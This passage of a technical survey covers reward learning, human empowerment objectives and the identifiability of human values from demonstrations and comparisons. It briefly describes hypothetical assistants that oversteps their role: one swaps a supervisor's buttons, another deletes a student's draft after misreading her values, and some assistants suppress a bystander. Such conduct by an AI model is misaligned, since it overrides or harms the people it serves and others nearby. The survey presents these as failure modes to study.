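E[ Σ γᵗ · I(aₜᴴ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

where aₜᴴ is the human's action, s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state and I is mutual information. They compute it from her actual behaviour and call it effective empowerment. Most earlier work used the largest value she could achieve by any behaviour. The difference matters at the fork. If she goes left nine times out of ten, her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits, and if she always goes left it is 0, even though the path is clear and takes her where she wants to go.

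Two learned functions estimate this quantity. One predicts the later states given what the human just did, and the other predicts them without that information. The more accurate the first prediction is than the second, the more her action mattered. Reinforcement learning then rewards the assistant for this difference in accuracy.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × (the human's average reward)

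so raising her empowerment raises a floor under her reward. Here β is again her reliability, because the proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational. It also assumes that she could reach any state and that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all of them. The average runs over those reward functions, so the theorem promises nothing to a person with one particular goal. An error model and a prior over goals have come back in, although the assistant never updates the prior.

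In the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant helped a simulated cook who imitated people. The scores are the reward the pair earned.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The empowerment assistant performed best in all three kitchens, but the reward-inference assistant was never clearly better than a random one, so empowerment was being compared with a version of goal inference that hardly worked. AssistanceZero later showed that goal inference can work with far more possible goals.

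### Finishing the obvious part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants, which often help at first and then write a long block of code that does the wrong thing. Its method, Empower, takes finished programs and cuts each at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of each token after the cut, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and tokens of probability 0.95, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.25, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth, a real decision, to the programmer.

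Eighteen programmers tried Empower and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using Empower more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the other model, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333.

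That supports stopping at decision points, but it doesn't compare this approach with an assistant trained on feedback or one that infers goals. Human judgment also influenced the threshold. The researchers chose a much looser one for the study, about 0.06, because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. And predicting what a programmer will type next already involves inferring what she is working towards, even if the system never represents it as a goal. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward function, which makes their method a special case of an assistance game.

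### Options she has no use for

The proxy fails when a person wants to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have far fewer holiday options, so an assistant that protected their options might try to stop them.

Maximising a person's possible influence can also fail when she wants to keep her options, if the assistant provides the wrong ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a world with four possible goals and seven switches that are irrelevant to all of them. One assistant lets the switches work and blocks every goal. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or change nothing, so her maximum empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and opens the way to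 the goals. She can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 possible histories and a maximum empowerment of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises her possible influence would therefore keep the switches working and block every goal.

Effective empowerment avoids this problem, because someone who cares only about the four goals has no reason to touch the switches, but it has another. If an assistant swaps the supervisor's buttons, so that "refund" sends a refusal and "refuse" sends a refund, her empowerment is unchanged because her actions still determine the outcome as completely as before. Yet she gets the opposite of what she wants every time until she notices. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure of this kind can detect such a swap. They conclude that positive guarantees have to come from measuring whether she could attain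 each goal on a list of candidates. The assistant then doesn't need to work out which goal is hers, but someone has to write a list that includes it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which shares out power among many people and over time, also relies on a model of how people behave.

An assistant that infers its user's goal can still disempower other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated user in small grids that she shared with a bystander. Compared with a random assistant, those that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, and those that inferred the user's goal did so in 49 to 96 per cent. The gap was widest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. The researchers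 suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to suppress, whereas the empowerment-maximising one already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

### The price of an unstated objective

A developer who trains a policy directly has no separate reward model to inspect. This is less of a disadvantage than it may seem, because a reward model is usually a neural network too, and inspecting it mostly means giving it outputs and looking at the scores. With the DPO formula, a developer can use the policy to score outputs in the same way.

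The scores are less trustworthy, however. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, which add a scoring layer on top of a language model's internal representations. Both can use the same language model, data and training objective. The implicit ones tended to generalise worse, especially to unfamiliar kinds of data, and the researchers trace this to a heavier reliance on superficial cues in the tokens. This makes sense because an implicit score is built from the probabilities of the exact words, and two replies that mean the same thing can have very different probabilities. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that scores for single tokens are also hard to interpret. For example, a low score on the digit 2 is informative only to someone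 who already knows the right answer.

The other drawback is that a policy transfers less well than a goal, as Russell argued. If the company starts to offer help by telephone, the supervisor may have to supply new examples or comparisons. This drawback is small for an assistant that does one familiar job under her supervision, but it grows with the number of situations in which the system has to act before anyone has judged its behaviour there.

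A stated objective can also be wrong in the new setting, as Alice's was when her robot came across lava. But before she sent the robot out, Alice could have looked up the value her function gave to lava.

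## What each kind of data can determine

Alice can look up the value of lava because she wrote the function herself. A function learned from data also gives lava a value, but that value may be an accident of training. Identifiability is the question of whether behaviour and feedback would determine a single reward function in the best case, with unlimited data and a correct error model.

### Reward functions that fit the same data

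*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f from the supervisor's true reward function to the data she would produce. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), since a learner would then see the same data whichever was true. With unlimited data, the learner can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but can't tell which member of the group it is.

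What the learner wants to do with the reward function is a second function, g, such as "find the best policy". The use is safe if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions, because every member of the group then gives the result that the true one would.

If the supervisor sends the short reply, A, 88 per cent of the time, her choices determine only how much better A is than B. With β = 2, A and B could be worth 1 and 0 to her, but they could also be worth −4 and −5. Either pair is enough for an assistant that only has to pick the better reply. The difference matters if the assistant may also leave the message unanswered, which is worth 0 to her, because it should then send A under the first pair and nothing under the second.

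### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for the main kinds of data. They assume a finite decision problem in which the learner knows how likely each next state is, the discount factor γ and the person's reliability β. The reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Two ways of changing a reward function turn out to matter most:

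- Potential shaping picks a number Φ(s) for every state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and replaces the reward by R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- Redistribution changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average, so that E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)].

When comparing two trajectories or fragments of trajectories, the person judges each by its total discounted reward, G = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula.

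| Data | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The policy of a maximum-entropy demonstrator | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
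| Comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |

The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators both choose by the exponential formula. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as if she would choose perfectly from then on, while the maximum-entropy demonstrator allows for the randomness of her later choices.

For the optimal demonstrator, a reward function R′ fits the data exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

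E[ R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under R. Ψ(s) is then the best total that anyone can expect from s under R′, so the condition requires R′ to make the same actions optimal. It leaves the cost of a bad action free, as long as there is one.

Comparisons of fragments determine the most, because fragments can have any length, including zero. An empty fragment has a total of 0. If P is the probability that the person prefers a single step to the empty fragment, then

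R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · log( P / (1 − P) )

and the learner can read off the reward for each possible step. It is less clear that anyone could give consistent answers to the question "Is this step better than nothing?"

The person's errors can help show how large a reward is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. Someone who never errs prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10, so no number of her comparisons of these outcomes will show whether to take it. If her errors follow the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, she prefers the win to the safe outcome 71 per cent of the time when it is worth 9 and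 75 per cent when it is worth 11. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the form of the noise, and many other kinds of error wouldn't reveal the size of a reward.

All five sources in the table are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from, but error-free comparisons of fragments sometimes aren't.

### Moving reward from one step to another

A message can be new, drafted or answered. The supervisor can send a short reply to a new message straight away, or draft a thorough one and then send it. In this example, γ and β are both 1, and the potential is 5 for the drafted state and 0 for the other two.

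| Step | Reward R | Change | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New → answered, with a short reply | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New → drafted | −1 | +5 | 4 |
| Drafted → answered | 3 | −5 | −2 |

Under R, drafting is a chore and sending a good reply is the reward for it, whereas under R′ drafting is a pleasure and sending is a chore. Under both, the short reply earns a total of 1 and the thorough one earns 2, so the best policy is to draft first. A Boltzmann-rational supervisor drafts 73 per cent of the time under both, and comparisons of complete histories are also the same.

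A comparison of fragments can distinguish R from R′. Suppose she compares two clips that start from a new message. One ends when she has sent the short reply, and the other ends when she has written the draft. Under R, the clips are worth 1 and −1, so she prefers the short reply with probability 0.88. Under R′, they are worth 1 and 4, so that probability is 0.05.

Shaping changes the total discounted reward of an n-step fragment by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. Two fragments of equal length with the same start and end change by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal the shaping. An infinite trajectory's total changes only by −Φ(s₀), because discounting shrinks the other term to zero. Comparisons of whole trajectories therefore leave shaping undetermined only when Φ is equal at all starting states.

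Economists reached similar conclusions about behaviour through their own models of choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021) with the result that behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential, and stresses that no better estimator can remove this limit. Rawat and Rust describe a wider problem in which the observer must also infer how the person discounts the future and what she believes her actions will lead to. For example, the supervisor might draft because she values thoroughness or because she expects customers to ignore short replies. Where the reward is obvious, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, an observer can instead infer the player's beliefs.

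### When the environment changes

Potential shaping is fairly harmless, since it preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics. Redistribution is a more serious problem.

Suppose the supervisor sometimes offers annoyed customers a voucher, which satisfies half of them and offends the other half. A satisfied customer is worth 2 to her and an offended one 0, so the offer is worth 1 on average. Her willingness to make the offer depends only on that average, so she would behave the same way if a satisfied customer were worth −8 and an offended one 10, which also average 1.

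The company then improves the voucher so that it satisfies 90 per cent of customers. Under her real values, the offer is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Under the other values, it is worth 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × 10 = −6.2, so an assistant that had learned those values would stop offering vouchers.

The alternative can be arbitrarily extreme. The new offer is worth 100 if a satisfied customer is worth 124.75 and an offended one −122.75, and these values still average 1 when the outcomes are equally likely. Skalse and colleagues prove that this works for all the changed actions at once. Whatever expected reward is chosen for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the original data and produces exactly those expected rewards.

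The result covers all three kinds of demonstration in the table but not the comparisons, because someone who compares trajectories can see an offended customer next to a satisfied one and say which she prefers. Russell hoped that a goal would transfer to new environments better than a policy. In this setting, that depends on the data from which the learner inferred the goal, and goals inferred from feedback transfer better than goals inferred from demonstrations. Even so, comparisons from the old environment can't determine the reward for a step that only becomes possible in the new one.

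A designer can rule out redistribution by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action. In a given environment, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations then determine as much about the reward as comparisons of trajectories do. But under this assumption, offering a voucher gets the same reward whether or not it offends the customer. The designer could give "offended customer" its own state and reward, but would then need data on what the supervisor does in that state.

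### A single reply

Much of the difference disappears when a task has only one step, as when a model answers a single prompt and the conversation ends. The answer fully determines the outcome, and there is no later step to move reward to. Shaping can only add the same constant to the reward for every answer to the prompt.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 gives three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The logarithms of the ratios fix the differences in reward:

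r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.69

r(y₂) − r(y₃) = log(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.10

If the same expert compares answers instead, she prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 0.6 / 0.9, or 67 per cent, and y₂ to y₃ with probability 0.3 / 0.4, or 75 per cent. The log odds are log 2 = 0.69 and log 3 = 1.10. Her demonstrations and her comparisons both determine these two numbers and leave the same constant undetermined.

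The connection is plainer with rankings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person ranks answers by picking the best one with probability given by the Boltzmann formula, then picking the best of those left in the same way, and so on. With two answers, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The expert would rank the three answers in the order y₁, y₂, y₃ with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The 0.6 is also the probability that she demonstrates y₁, so a demonstration is the top item in a ranking of everything she could have written. One would expect this from Jeon and colleagues' idea of feedback as a choice from a set of options. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) likewise unifies RLHF and maximum-entropy IRL.

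*IR³* (2026) uses the one-step relation differently, treating a language model trained with RLHF as the expert. It mixes one response from that model with several from a baseline model, then trains a separate network to identify which response came from the RLHF model. The network's scores estimate the reward that would explain the change in behaviour, and developers can inspect them for signs that training rewarded the wrong thing. The paper acknowledges that several reward functions could explain the same change.

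The equivalence depends on the expert being equally reliable at writing and at judging. If her β is 1 when she writes and 2 when she compares, a learner that uses β = 1 for both will infer reward differences twice as large from her comparisons as from her writing. Since people often judge answers better than they write them, developers can't assume equal reliability.

### Answers the expert never gives

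When the number of demonstrations is limited, the two sources also differ in coverage. Suppose a fourth answer is worth 6 less than y₁ and a fifth is worth 12 less. The expert gives the fourth about 1.5 times in 1,000 and the fifth about 4 times in a million. After 100 demonstrations the learner has probably seen neither, so it can't tell the poor answer from the disastrous one, or either of them from a good answer the expert hadn't thought of.

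Feedback can cover bad answers that she hasn't written. The AI system can produce the fourth answer and show it to her next to y₃, which she will prefer 98.5 per cent of the time. A few such comparisons are enough to establish that the fourth answer is worse. This matters because training steers a policy towards whatever the learned reward function scores highly, which may well include answers that no expert would give.

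Zhu and colleagues prove that when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the usual best-fitting estimate converges on it as comparisons accumulate, but a policy trained on that estimate can still fail. A pessimistic version of the estimate gives better policies if the comparisons cover enough of what the policy might do. Pessimism helps because an estimate is more likely to overrate answers when there is little data about them.

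Comparisons also have to link the items being scored, directly or through a chain. If raters compare refund replies only with each other and delivery replies only with each other, the learner can add 10 to every refund score without contradicting any rater. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its learned values match the true ones among trajectories linked by a chain of comparisons, and notes that this doesn't extend to trajectories outside the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a fairly small number of well-chosen comparisons can in principle cover every trajectory, but in practice nobody knows whether the reward has that form.

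Demonstrations cover excellent answers better than feedback does. An expert may write a reply that the AI system would never have produced, and a rater who sees only the system's own attempts can't choose that reply. So demonstrations are most informative about what good work looks like, and feedback is most informative about what the system currently does, including its mistakes.

### What a rater is comparing

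The advantage of comparisons over demonstrations in longer tasks depends on the assumption that people judge a fragment by the reward it collects. Knox and colleagues argue that people often don't. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

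They propose that people judge a fragment by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable effects and there is no discounting,

regret = V(start) − ( total reward + V(end) )

where V is the most that anyone could still earn from a state. The person prefers the fragment with less regret, again with Boltzmann noise. When chance is involved, regret depends on the decision and not on how it turned out, so a winning lottery ticket is still a bad purchase.

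In the message example, V is 2 for a new message, 3 for a drafted one and 0 for an answered one. Sending the short reply has a regret of 2 − (1 + 0) = 1, and drafting has a regret of 2 − (−1 + 3) = 0. A supervisor who judges by regret therefore prefers the clip of drafting with probability 0.73, while one who judges by summed reward prefers the short reply with probability 0.88.

That 0.73 is also how often she drafts when she does the work herself. It is the same under the shaped reward function R′, because shaping changes V by exactly the amount that keeps regret unchanged. So if people judge by regret, their comparisons of fragments cannot distinguish R from R′, and feedback no longer provides the extra information that behaviour lacks. Redistribution also leaves regret unchanged, so the problem with new environments returns.

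Knox and colleagues nevertheless prove that regret-based preferences are identifiable, because they ask for less. They want the learner to recover the set of optimal policies, and comparisons by regret always allow this, with or without noise. Summed reward can fail their test in three situations:

- The person never errs, as in the gamble above.
- Tasks can end early. Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes the agent avoid the goal for ever, but it doesn't change any comparison between fragments of equal length.
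- Every fragment has one step. Nothing in the comparisons then fixes the discount factor, so they can't determine how to weigh this step against later ones.

Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem with early endings by allowing fragments of different lengths, and the problem with the discount factor by assuming that the learner knows it. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use one-step fragments. This causes no problem if the conversation ends after one reply. If it continues, the developer has to decide how much a better position later in the conversation is worth.

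Participants compared short clips of a van delivering a package on a grid, to test whether a regret model or a summed-reward model fits people's preferences better. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each square of road. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for summed reward and 50 per cent for guessing. It also led to near-optimal driving more often when there was little training data, though both models did well with enough data.

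The difference in fit is small, though the task didn't favour the regret model. That model assumes that people can recognise the best decisions, and Knox and colleagues designed the task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best driving was hard to work out from most squares. But the participants had practised the task and knew its rewards. A supervisor who judges a fragment of a long piece of work in a field she doesn't know well may have to rely on what she can see in the fragment itself.

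### When a second source helps

Two data sources are incomparable if each can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. For example, shaping changes long-run action values, but some shaping leaves the totals for whole episodes unchanged. Redistribution changes those totals but not the action values. A learner with both kinds of data can therefore rule out changes to the reward function that either kind alone would allow.

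If one source of data can distinguish every pair of reward functions that another can, the other source adds no information. In the table, comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every possible step, so demonstrations from the same environment would be redundant given unlimited data and correct error models. Using both can therefore help only if data are limited, coverage is uneven or the error models may be wrong. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment.

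Data from a second environment can help more than another kind of data from the first. Let x be the value of a satisfied customer and y the value of an offended one, and let making no offer be worth 0. The supervisor's behaviour with the old voucher gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. Her behaviour with the new voucher gives 0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8. The only solution to both equations is x = 2 and y = 0.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate both the average score people give a response and how much their opinions of it vary. Comparisons between responses can't determine these numbers on their own, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the preferences unchanged. A little extra data can determine them, if people also say whether single responses score above each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose 84 per cent of people put a reply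 above 0 and 69 per cent put it above 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0 is one standard deviation below the average and 1 is half a standard deviation below it, so the average and the standard deviation are both about 2.

More data of the same kind can't do this. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if raters may also be inattentive or favour a default answer, any set of rewards can fit their comparisons. This is another reason the table holds only for a learner with the right error model.

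### Acting on a reward that stays ambiguous

Skalse and colleagues' test for whether a use is safe gives a yes-or-no answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test treats trivial and disastrous disagreements between candidate rewards alike, and that it is often hard to carry out. They measure the possible damage instead.

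Their method treats each piece of feedback as a constraint. "This demonstration is within 0.5 of the best possible" rules out some reward functions, and "she prefers this trajectory to that one" rules out others. The functions that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. For any decision x, such as a choice of policy, L(r, x) is the loss that it would cause if r were the true reward. Most existing methods pick some r from the feasible set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli choose the x that minimises

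max L(r, x) over every r in the feasible set

and report the value of this worst-case loss, which they call the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. If it is too high, the developer knows to collect more feedback before relying on the result.

The estimate with the smallest worst-case error may be one that the feedback rules out. If the feedback shows that some reward is either 0 or 1, guessing 0.5 limits the error to 0.5, while guessing 0 or 1 risks an error of 1. Unlike Bayesian IRL, the method assigns no probabilities to the candidates, so a far-fetched reward function that fits the feedback counts as much as a plausible one. In inverse reward design, the robot similarly plans for the worst of a sample of reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli note that several imitation methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, also guard against the worst case.

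Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates only how much better one policy is than another by the person's own values. It computes the largest and smallest differences that the feasible set allows and reports the midpoint. In a small simulation, a person valued three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and preferred always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. From six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of policies, Rob-ReL computed that this difference was between −0.62 and 1.02. It reported 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have been wrong by 1.64.

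The simulation is only an illustration, but the range includes negative numbers, so all six pieces of feedback together were not enough to determine which way she would rather steer.

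## Separating values from mistakes in behaviour

These identifiability results assume that the learner knows how the supervisor turns her values into choices. In practice the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess can make a mistake look like a value. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano argues that telling the two apart would be difficult even if the learner had unlimited computing power and knew what the supervisor would do in every situation.

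### Working from a complete policy

Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table includes her answers to any question about her preferences, so asking her more would add nothing. The learner must extract some reasonable approximation of what she wants, in any form.

Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out the practical difficulties of real systems, but he considers it far from solved. Modelling people as rational agents who make random errors is inaccurate. Evolution shaped the many processes behind their decisions, so the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what we mean by a person's values. He doubts that describing how people depart from their goals is any easier than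 describing their behaviour completely.

Ordinary machine learning doesn't supply such a description, because it improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. The lookup table already predicts her perfectly, and a system that acts on it will repeat her mistakes.

The error model therefore matters most when the aim is to outperform the supervisor. In the example of the two replies, it accounts for the whole difference between the imitator and the system that treats her thorough replies, 12 per cent of the total, as slips. This is why Christiano calls it "the main affair". If she sent those replies to customers with complicated problems, they weren't slips, and the system that "corrects" them serves her worse than the imitator does.

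### Opposite values, identical behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) formalised this worry as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The two replies are enough to show its main idea. So far the assistant has assumed that β is positive, meaning that the supervisor tends to pick what she values more. If β were negative, she would tend to pick what she values less.

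- If she values speed (A is worth 1 and B is worth 0) and β = 2, she sends A with probability 0.88, as before.
- If she values thoroughness (A is worth 0 and B is worth 1) and β = −2, she sends A with probability e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²) = 1 / 1.135 = 0.88.

The two probabilities are equal because the formula depends only on β times the difference in reward, and changing the sign of both leaves the product the same. Each A multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by 0.88 / 0.88 = 1, and each B by 0.12 / 0.12 = 1. After a million replies the assistant is as unsure as it was at the start, although it should send short replies under one hypothesis and thorough ones under the other.

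Observing her in other environments doesn't separate her values from her mistakes. We could use a second environment to work out how much she valued vouchers because we knew the error model. Without a known error model, someone who values thoroughness but consistently acts against her own values behaves the same way in every environment as someone who values speed and acts accordingly.

Mindermann and Armstrong use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward function into her policy, including all her biases and mistakes. If R is her reward function, p her planner and π her policy, then p(R) = π. The learner sees π and wants to know R. Their first result is that

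for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π

Let p be the planner that outputs the supervisor's policy π whatever reward function it is given. Any reward function paired with p produces her behaviour, so her behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

The paper combines this with an earlier result about corrupted rewards. Whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. Since the supervisor's behaviour doesn't exclude that reward function, the assistant can't rule out a loss of that size.

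### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and a person who defeats herself at every turn sounds like a complicated theory. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They point out that three absurd explanations always fit:

- She values nothing, and her planner outputs π regardless.
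- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build any of these absurd explanations from π. Running the planner on the reward function gives π for every explanation that fits her behaviour, including the true one. A few extra lines of code can therefore turn the simplest explanation into any of the absurd ones, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest.

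The true explanation, a planner p with a reward function R, also has a counterpart with the opposite values, (−p, −R). The planner −p flips the sign of the reward function and then applies p. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour, and the program for (−p, −R) is only slightly longer.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong every bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so picking one account requires information that isn't in π. The claim that the true explanation is more complex is only a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. But even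 if the true explanation were the simplest of all, its twin would be almost as simple, so a preference for simplicity would give the assistant little reason to choose between them.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a mistake

People often agree when they judge someone else's preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. Anyone who uses the Boltzmann formula with a positive β has already made one, which is enough to rule out the explanation with a negative β in the example of the two replies.

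Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much of the error model a system could learn from data. They give an example of why designers shouldn't simply choose a bias and build it in. A student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misjudges how long the work will take and misses the deadline. A system that attributes the delay to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude instead that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

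They trained a neural network as the planner, so that it predicted a person's moves from a map and a reward function. To infer someone's values, the system adjusted a guessed reward function until the network's predictions matched what she did. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough to escape the theorem, so they added one of two further assumptions:

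- The system knows what the person wants in some tasks. It learns how she plans from those, then infers her rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to plan like a simulated optimal agent, and then the system adjusts the network and the rewards together.

The experiment used simulated people who planned in six ways (optimally, short-sightedly, with too much or too little confidence, and with two kinds of inconsistency over time), each with and without random noise. The scores show how much of the available reward a system could earn by planning with the rewards it had inferred.

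| How the system modelled the person | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that she was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned her planning from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planning and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned planning and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The system with neither further assumption inferred almost useless rewards, even though it predicted 72 per cent of an optimal person's moves on new maps, compared with 64 per cent for the system that started near optimal.

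Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their results because the neural network planned imprecisely. For an optimal person, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1 per cent of the available reward, while the learned planners earned about 87 per cent. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Learning looks better in their full results, where the exact algorithm beat learning from known rewards on every person without noise, but fell to 9 per cent on some of the noisy ones and averaged only 72 per cent. The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks is a bigger limitation, since people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks.

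Researchers have since relaxed other assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates people's biases from their behaviour using a model that accounts for attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still learning, so it can't assume that her policy stays fixed. It also doesn't assume that she is noisily optimal.

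### How far a wrong model misleads

No error model will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong values or to terrible ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) found that both can happen.

In their bad case, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. The learner's model of her is right with one exception. If θ is very close to 0, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval, say around 0.7. The interval can be so narrow that she hardly ever picks a number in it, so the model predicts her choices almost perfectly. But if the learner sees only one number and it is in that interval, θ is almost certainly close to 0, yet the learner takes the number as evidence that she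 prefers high numbers.

This takes an unlucky match between her quirk and the data. Hong and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × (error in the model of her behaviour)

The error in the model is the KL divergence between the supervisor's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, averaged over the situations she meets. The constant c is larger when her choices distinguish more sharply between values of θ. The main condition is roughly that, as the reward for something rises, an option that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. This natural-sounding condition fails in at least one simple navigation task.

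They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then gradually moved the learner's model of the players from near-optimal play towards this network. As the model became more accurate, so did the learner's estimate of where the pad was, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible estimate.

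The test was easy because the learner's model moved directly towards the truth. Milli and Dragan's example shows that a model can get better at predicting people while getting worse at inferring their goals. The researchers also knew where the pad was, so they could tell which moves were mistakes.

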